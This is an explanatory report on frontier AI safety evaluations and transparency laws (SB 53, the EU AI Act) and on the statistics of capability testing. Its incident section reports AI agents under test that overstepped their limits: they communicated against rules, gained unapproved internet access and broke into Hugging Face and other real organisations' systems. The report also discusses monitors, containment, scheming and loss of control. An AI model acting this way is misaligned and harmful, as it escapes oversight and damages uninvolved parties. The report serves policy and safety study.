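# Pre-Deployment Safety Evaluations and Transparency Requirements for Frontier AI Developers

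## What frontier AI developers are and why governments want tests and disclosure

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write prose and computer code, answer questions in chemistry and law, and operate software, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Governments worried about the dangers of the technology have mostly used two tools. A pre-deployment evaluation is a structured test of a model before release that helps decide whether and how to release it. A transparency requirement is a legal duty on the developer to disclose how it assesses and handles risk.

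Tests and disclosure supply information, but neither makes a model safer by itself. Governments still start with them, largely because of how developers make these models and which facts about them stay inside the company.

### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of simple processing units whose connections each have a numerical strength, or weight. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them when the network makes errors on its training examples. Over many examples, the network picks up patterns that nobody programmed. As a result, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Finding out what a model can do therefore requires testing it.

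Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This yields a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Developers train it further on specialised data (fine-tuning) and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model receives positive feedback for good outputs and negative feedback for bad ones. The feedback may come from a person or from an automatic check on whether an answer is correct. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

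The model then goes into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and filters. Software around a model can also let it plan, remember and use tools over many steps, and people call the result an AI agent. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They also report that progress, which for years came mostly from bigger pre-training runs, increasingly comes from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. This shift complicates the measure that most laws use.

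### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

That yardstick is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. One Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 53,000 such chips for ten weeks.

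In the United States, the usual threshold is 10^26 operations of training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it in 2023, as does California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). The California act also places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25. Heim and Koessler reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace the tenfold gap between the thresholds amounts to only about twenty months of growth.

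The number of operations used to train a model can indicate how dangerous it is because of scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's errors fall in a regular way as pre-training compute rises. A model that makes fewer errors tends to be more capable, and much of that capability can serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones. Heim and Koessler add practical reasons for using this measure: a developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets, and the cost of compute keeps small firms below the threshold.

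There are also serious objections to using compute as the measure. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe that compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, and that gains now come partly from computation at the time of use. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems.

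Experts disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training and that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, with 14% the largest case they knew of. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Lawmakers chose a broader count. SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, and a recital of the EU act also includes everything done to enhance the model before deployment. The 1% figure dates from 2024, before developers relied so heavily on reinforcement learning, so the lawmakers' choice looks better now than it did then.

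Most writers on the subject treat compute as a first filter that is easy to apply and useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. European law follows the filter idea fairly closely. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, crossing 10^25 floating-point operations creates only a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. Developers may contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (2025). In the findings of California's act, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind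 the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### The three risks that most rules target

Most discussions start with biological and chemical weapons. The worry is that a model could give a novice the expert help needed to make one, from facts about pathogens to laboratory instructions. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule this out. It remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials would still hinder an attacker.

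The evidence is more direct for cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws, so it is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the day lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study from November, reports that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Such break-ins are far from a permanent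 loss of control, but they make the risk harder to treat as pure speculation.

Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on the first international safety report, sort the evidence on AI harms into two groups. Scams, fake intimate images, bias and privacy violations already have clear victims. The evidence for AI-enabled biological attack, hacking and loss of control was growing but partial, and experts who read the same material disagreed over whether large-scale harm was decades or months away. The rules target this second, less certain group because a legislature can learn about scams case by case, while the first attack with an engineered pathogen might be catastrophic. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage. They also advise asking about marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what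 people could already do with a search engine.

### What developers know, and the evidence dilemma

Companies hold much of the evidence about these risks. They have the model before anyone else does, run most of the tests, and see how people use it. Outsiders see far less, especially when a company uses a model internally without releasing it. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Bommasani et al.) scored 14 major developers on what they made public. Average scores were 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures against them, and 15% for the effects of models once in use.

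Tobacco companies suppressed independent research for years, and oil companies documented climate risk internally while misrepresenting it in public. Bommasani and colleagues cite these precedents but do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency themselves. They argue that when the party with the knowledge also has a commercial interest, somebody independent should be able to check its claims. Developers also don't know everything, and thousands of outside researchers will look in places that a company's own staff would not.

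Policymakers therefore have to decide before the evidence is complete. The first *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio and published in 2025, called this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary and are hard to remove, but those that wait for proof may find that capabilities have jumped and it is too late to prepare. The dilemma is harder for AI than for older technologies because there is less time. The United States required seat belts in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the three-point belt, and Bommasani and colleagues doubt that society has nearly that long for AI.

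Disclosure looks like a way around the dilemma because it produces the missing evidence and commits a government to little else. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* sets out the case for starting with structured transparency, to build evidence for later regulation without freezing a technology of great economic and scientific promise. Disclosure also takes fairly little extra work, since companies already produce much of the information for their own purposes. Critics answer that publishing documents can become an end in itself, which some scholars call "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues partly agree. They see transparency as a means that often needs separate verification before anyone can be held to account. The dilemma also creates a second weakness, since evidence helps only if it arrives and someone acts on it before the harm occurs.

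### Disclose, test, seek approval

Regulation here can impose duties of very different weight. A duty to disclose requires the developer to publish information or report it to an authority, for example about its safety practices, an incident, or the start of a large training run. If this is the only duty, the developer may test as little as it likes, as long as it is honest about it. A duty to test requires the developer to do a minimum amount of evaluation, and perhaps to let outsiders evaluate the model, whether or not the public sees the results.

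Under an approval system, a developer cannot release a model until it has given an authority enough evidence to win its consent. American pesticide regulation works this way. Agencies review toxicity studies, and the rules allow conditional registrations and emergency exemptions so that farmers do not lose crops while waiting for approval. Under disclosure, the public is harmed if everyone has misjudged the model, while under approval, an authority that is slow or too cautious harms the developer and everyone who would have benefited.

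Actual laws mix these elements. The 2023 executive order mostly asked for disclosure, including the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The EU act also requires developers to evaluate their models and reduce risk. Neither requires a regulator's approval before release.

### From Bletchley to "trust but verify"

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane and co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which supplied much of the vocabulary for safety testing. The paper proposed testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them for harm, and using the results to inform decisions about training and release.

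Governments took up the idea within months. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they secured the weights and share red-teaming results. In November, at Bletchley Park in England, governments including the United States signed a declaration that singled out the risks at the frontier of AI and favoured a "proportionate" approach to regulation. The summit also commissioned the international safety reports. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were not legally binding. The commitments cover safety testing, public transparency and more detailed disclosure to trusted recipients such as the developers' home governments.

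California tried to go further the same year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, a common criticism of compute thresholds. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order, which ended the federal reporting duty.

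After the veto, Newsom convened the working group whose final report (by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues) appeared in June 2025. The group endorsed no particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would design their own safety practices, because they know their technology best, and would be asked to publish them. To let others check the developers' claims, the group proposed legal protection for independent evaluators' research, protection from retaliation for employees who report wrongdoing, and a system for reporting harmful incidents to government.

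Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt his legislation around these ideas. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the amended SB 53 as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law, with a disclosure duty in place of SB 1047's limits on release. Newsom signed it that September. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the act as "trust but verify" in practice and note that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), however, Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that the act binds companies to their own commitments but argues that it has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

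## What counts as "before deployment"

Whether a test takes place "before deployment" depends on what counts as deployment, and a frontier model may have many users long before the public can try it.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and staff often start working with them before training ends. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on", according to the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model), quoted in Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts the usual period before release at weeks or months.

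Internal use covers much more than testing. Staff may have the model write code, analyse experiments or help design its successor, often with fewer restrictions than customers have. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change a company's code or launch training runs.

Selected outsiders, including government staff and contractors, may also test the model before release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that in May 2026 a minister told the House of Commons that the UK's AI Security Institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Among the contractors, Irregular provides test environments for Anthropic. The developer may then give chosen customers the model for their own work,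 which is a limited release, or let anyone sign up, which is a general release. After general release, the developer keeps updating the model. Some developers also publish the weights, so people can download the model and run it on their own machines. A model can stop at any of these stages, and some never leave the company.

### Where California and the EU draw the line

California's SB 53 defines deploying as making "a frontier model available to a third party" so that the third party can use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software (full text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The definition excludes giving a third party the model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, so neither internal use nor a contractor's test triggers that duty.

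SB 53 covers internal use separately. A large developer's published safety framework must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its internal-use assessments. Kwon and Casper point out that the act doesn't define "extensively", which lets each company decide when its own use counts as extensive.

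The EU AI Act uses "placing on the market" as its threshold, which Article 3 defines as "the first making available" of an AI system or general-purpose model "on the Union market". Making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point from the Act. Open Future (2025), a European think tank, highlights that the definition of a general-purpose model also has an exception for models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

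Once a developer does sell a model in Europe, though, its duties also cover the model's earlier development. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) date the start of a model's lifecycle to the beginning of its large pre-training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that developers of models with systemic risk, the act's most demanding category, must assess risks along that entire lifecycle. A company that plans to sell such a model in Europe therefore has to start assessing risks during training, though it may have no duties if it never sells the model.

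Pistillo calls it an open question whether the act covers models that stay inside a company. The argument for coverage relies partly on a second trigger, "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for the company's "own use" in the Union. The act also applies where the system's output "is used in the Union", which might cover a model running on American servers. The argument against coverage relies on the exclusions for research and testing. Kwon and Casper think the research exception is narrow because it covers only systems that a company develops and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research. Recital 97 supports both sides. It exempts a company's own model used in purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

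### Two companies whose tests caused the harm

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the most capable of these models was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents, although they were supposed to work separately. Agents gained unapproved internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity that month, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations after repairs, and on 11 July agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion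 on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Most public information about those early weeks, in May and June, comes from OpenAI. The company asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

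OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype, so a test required before release could not have prevented the breach. The company also did not "deploy" the prototype as California's SB 53 defines the term, so it owed no transparency report, although the law's duties on internal use still applied. The breach may not have been a reportable incident either. If an incident causes no death, injury or catastrophic damage, SB 53 covers it only if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company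 offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests that the bill might therefore not cover the breach that prompted it.

OpenAI's news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. The earliest cases dated from April, but Anthropic found them only on 24 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic sees the episode as closer to an operational failure than a failure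 of the models' values, but that is its own judgement, and it was still discussing an outside review with METR.

In both cases the companies had left off the safeguards that protect their released models, to measure everything the models could do. A test of hacking ability combines a capable model, few restrictions and an instruction to attack, so it can be more dangerous than the finished product. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate of compromise could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic writes that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

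### Limited releases, updates and published weights

Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected users. This looks like deployment under SB 53, whose definition sets no minimum number of users and covers giving the model to any third party for its own use. That changes if the recipients' primary purpose is to evaluate the model, and an early-access programme can easily mix use and evaluation. Anthropic did publish a system card for Mythos Preview. In the EU, commercial supply to a single customer seems to be enough.

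"Before deployment" is harder to define when a developer widens access to a model later. SB 53 calls for a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model. Opening an unchanged model to millions of new users fits neither description, although it greatly raises the chance that somebody will misuse it. A careful developer would test again at that point, but the law's wording does not clearly require it to.

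Updates raise the same kind of difficulty. A large developer in California sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that in the EU, further development by the original developer never creates a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model at the EU threshold of 10^25. The original developer must still reassess a model with systemic risk when its capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper note that the developer decides what is material.

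A new tool or a weaker filter can also make a system more dangerous while its weights stay the same. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a broader rule, under which any material change in a high-risk system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger reassessment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The rule would also cover wider access, though someone would still have to decide what "material" means.

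Publishing a model's weights is different because the developer cannot undo it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, tighten its filters or cut off an abusive customer. None of these measures works on a copy on someone else's computer, and whoever holds the copy can retrain it. Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights, and the committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in British rules. Publication counts as deployment in California, where the definition includes copying and modification. In Europe, even free distribution counts if it is part of a commercial activity. These definitions are sensible, but testing before publication must also cover what people could do after removing the model's protections, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights later. If thieves copied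 unreleased weights, the same problem would arise without anyone having decided to release them.

### Does a test timed to release come too late?

Critics of testing timed to release argue that a model can do harm before release, that developers use their strongest models internally for long periods before then, and that duties and outside scrutiny mostly begin at release. If so, a test held just before release comes too late to address some of the risk. Kwon and Casper trace the problem to rules for ordinary products, which assume that a company finishes a product before anyone uses it and that the risk comes from use outside the company.

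The summer's breaches show that models can cause harm by hacking before release, but not that the harm would be catastrophic. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, although its agents did obtain some private data from Hugging Face. The argument for testing earlier is weaker for other risks. An outsider who wants help with a biological weapon needs access to the model, so a test shortly before release is early enough unless someone steals the weights.

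There is strong evidence that models spend a long time in internal use. Developers can reply that they start checking models before release. Before July, for instance, OpenAI was already using automated systems to monitor models' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but those monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the breach.

Some duties begin before release. California, New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that existing rules don't specify what developers should disclose about that use. Kwon and Casper stress that regulators also have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with drug companies,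 which must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing.

One remedy is to test at checkpoints during training. OpenAI later found that, in a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed beyond their limits and communicated without permission. A check partway through might have revealed the increase. But OpenAI found the pattern after using what it learned from the breach to improve its monitors, so an ordinary check in May might not have caught it. A clean result at one checkpoint is also weak evidence about the model after several more weeks of training.

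Another approach is to assess a model before staff start to rely on it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment and test beforehand for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer does not share. Customers expect numbered, stable versions, but a company can retrain an internal system or connect it to new tools at any time. It may therefore be unclear when an assessment is due, and one from March may not describe the system in use in June.

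Both remedies mean more tests of models that nobody understands well yet, so containment becomes more urgent. Anthropic now argues that test environments, including those that contractors build, increasingly need to be as secure as any other system its models run in. OpenAI has promised stronger isolation. It also requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all tool-using training and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the breach. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but this too is a company's own reconstruction after the event.

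Companies can relax these voluntary measures when they become expensive. OpenAI says its pause in training after the breach brought significant cost and delay. Some lawmakers want binding rules. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought containment language in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The British committee proposes letting a new regulator pause high-risk training and testing, and applying safeguards during development.

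## Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. The hacking tests that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic were capability evaluations. Others test whether a model can help with biological weapons or automate AI research. Testers can't let someone attempt these harms, so they measure something safer and infer the potential for harm from the result. Most arguments about capability evaluations are about that inference.

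### From a threat to a score

Testing starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what they would need from the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes a sample threat model. In it, a small group with about $15,000, and no more than an undergraduate science degree between them, tries to synthesise a pathogen from the US government's highest-risk category. The sample assumes that specialised laboratory technique stops most such groups, so a model that gave them PhD-level advice in a form they could follow would be a worry.

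Testers then choose a stand-in they can measure. In the sample, it is a set of questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, because expert consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step. The questions leave out pathogens that people have used as weapons, and they don't test manual skill. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before they pick a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and to explain how the tasks relate to the real world.

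Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but the model only has to recognise the right answer. In an agentic task, the model has a computer and a goal and must work out the steps itself. This is closer to real misuse but much harder to set up.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, extra training, more computing time or the removal of safeguards. Without it, a low score may only mean that the model misread the instructions or refused to answer. But if testers keep adjusting a prompt until the model does well on a particular set of questions, the final score partly reflects their familiarity with those questions. The network's guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final run.

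A model's score of 70% is hard to interpret without human scores on the same test. Comparing the model with novices shows whether it could add to what an amateur already knows, and comparing it with experts shows whether it could substitute for one.

A program can mark simple answers. For long ones, testers often have another AI model apply a marking scheme, and they check a sample by hand. They also have to decide how to combine repeated attempts. A model that solves a task once in five tries gets full marks if any success counts, but 20% if the testers take the average. Counting any success suits a threat in which the attacker can keep trying without consequence. An average is better where one failure would give the attacker away.

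Finally, testers compare the score with a threshold, ideally one they fixed beforehand. In the sample from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on the multiple-choice questions. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting ability, because the questions are much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the ability, so further testing is needed. Easy tests can often rule out an ability but not confirm it, so they stop being useful once models pass them. A researcher writing for METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and concludes that biology benchmarks alone can no longer rule the risk out.

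### Ten runs against a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether an AI agent can complete a cyberattack for someone who already has access to a company's network. In "The Last Ones", the agent must take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. It also sets models short hacking puzzles, but each tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across several machines.

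AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. This increase does not necessarily mean that the model became twice as good in a month.

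Ten runs cannot support that conclusion. The quantity of interest is the true success rate, the share of runs that the model would finish if the institute could repeat the test endlessly. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit reasonably well with what the testers saw. Wilson's formula for this interval works well with small samples. If p is the observed share of successes, n the number of runs and z = 1.96 (the value for 95%), then:

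centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = [z ÷ (1 + z²/n)] × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For 3 successes in 10, the centre is 35.6% and the half-width 24.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it runs from roughly 31% to 83%. Any true rate between 31% and 60% fits both results. Overlapping intervals don't by themselves establish whether the checkpoints differ, but Fisher's exact test, which compares the two results directly, doesn't show a clear difference either. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, the institute would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint.

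The case for a real improvement therefore depends on other evidence, such as a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but the newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The April failure was hard to interpret because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the test did not show how well it could attack the industrial part.

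Small samples are most misleading when a model never succeeds, because a developer would like to treat zero successes as reassurance. If the true success rate is p, the chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate consistent with n failures at the usual 5% level. That rate is about 3/n when p is small, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. Ten failures in a row are therefore consistent with a true rate as high as 26% (the approximation gives 30%). Testers need about 300 runs with no successes to lower this limit to 1%, and even 1% matters if an attacker can run the model hundreds of times.

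At a success rate of 3 out of 10, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. In a real company, though, a failed attempt may set off an alarm. The simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the tests do not penalise the model for conspicuous behaviour. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

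More runs would narrow the interval, but the result would still describe only one network. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents a method for building such networks in bulk and a set of 1,148 of them, which combines 287 attack sequences with four network settings each. In tests of four models, success fell by about ten percentage points from the simplest network setting to the largest, and rose substantially when the agents knew which services to attack and which known flaws those services had. A test on one network with one briefing cannot show either effect.

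### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

AISI's test measures what an agent does alone. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it, and the most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers were concerned that a novice might learn to recreate a virus from its genetic sequence, so they set five tasks as a stand-in: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. The virus in the fourth task was a type that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells.

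The trial ran from June to August 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training but no instruction in technique, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which was completing the three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

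Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) achieved this, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, however, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they calculated about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and 73% for a tripling. There were also hints of an effect. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

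Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI access would make someone 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a large help. This analysis deserves less weight than the main outcome because the researchers turned to it after low completion rates had weakened the planned one. Its most useful figure is probably the upper limit, which makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models more than roughly tripled such novices' chance of success.

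Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that the models helped so little partly because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants also often requested the wrong DNA fragments on the models' advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the transcripts with colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the RAND Corporation. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also report that advice from 2026 models is more accurate. The trial was sound, but the models it tested are no longer at the frontier.

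A parallel case in cybersecurity shows how quickly a null result can become outdated. In an earlier RAND trial, access to chatbots from August 2025 gave people no statistically significant advantage on hacking puzzles, and almost nobody solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, an agent that can run commands by itself, solved each of the same puzzles in under an hour, for a total of less than $20, with prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. By then, measuring how much a chatbot helps a person was partly the wrong test, because the agent could solve the puzzles with little human involvement.

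Trials are also too slow to run before every release. The biology trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out in that time. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The co-author who wrote for METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the quick benchmarks that developers use for every model can still be trusted. He accepts that this works only when a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out models with published weights.

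### One model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it from the model's results on software tasks of different lengths. It uses the horizon as a proxy for the ability to carry out threats such as the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which an AI system spreads outside anyone's control. Both would require long stretches of competent work without help. METR's estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

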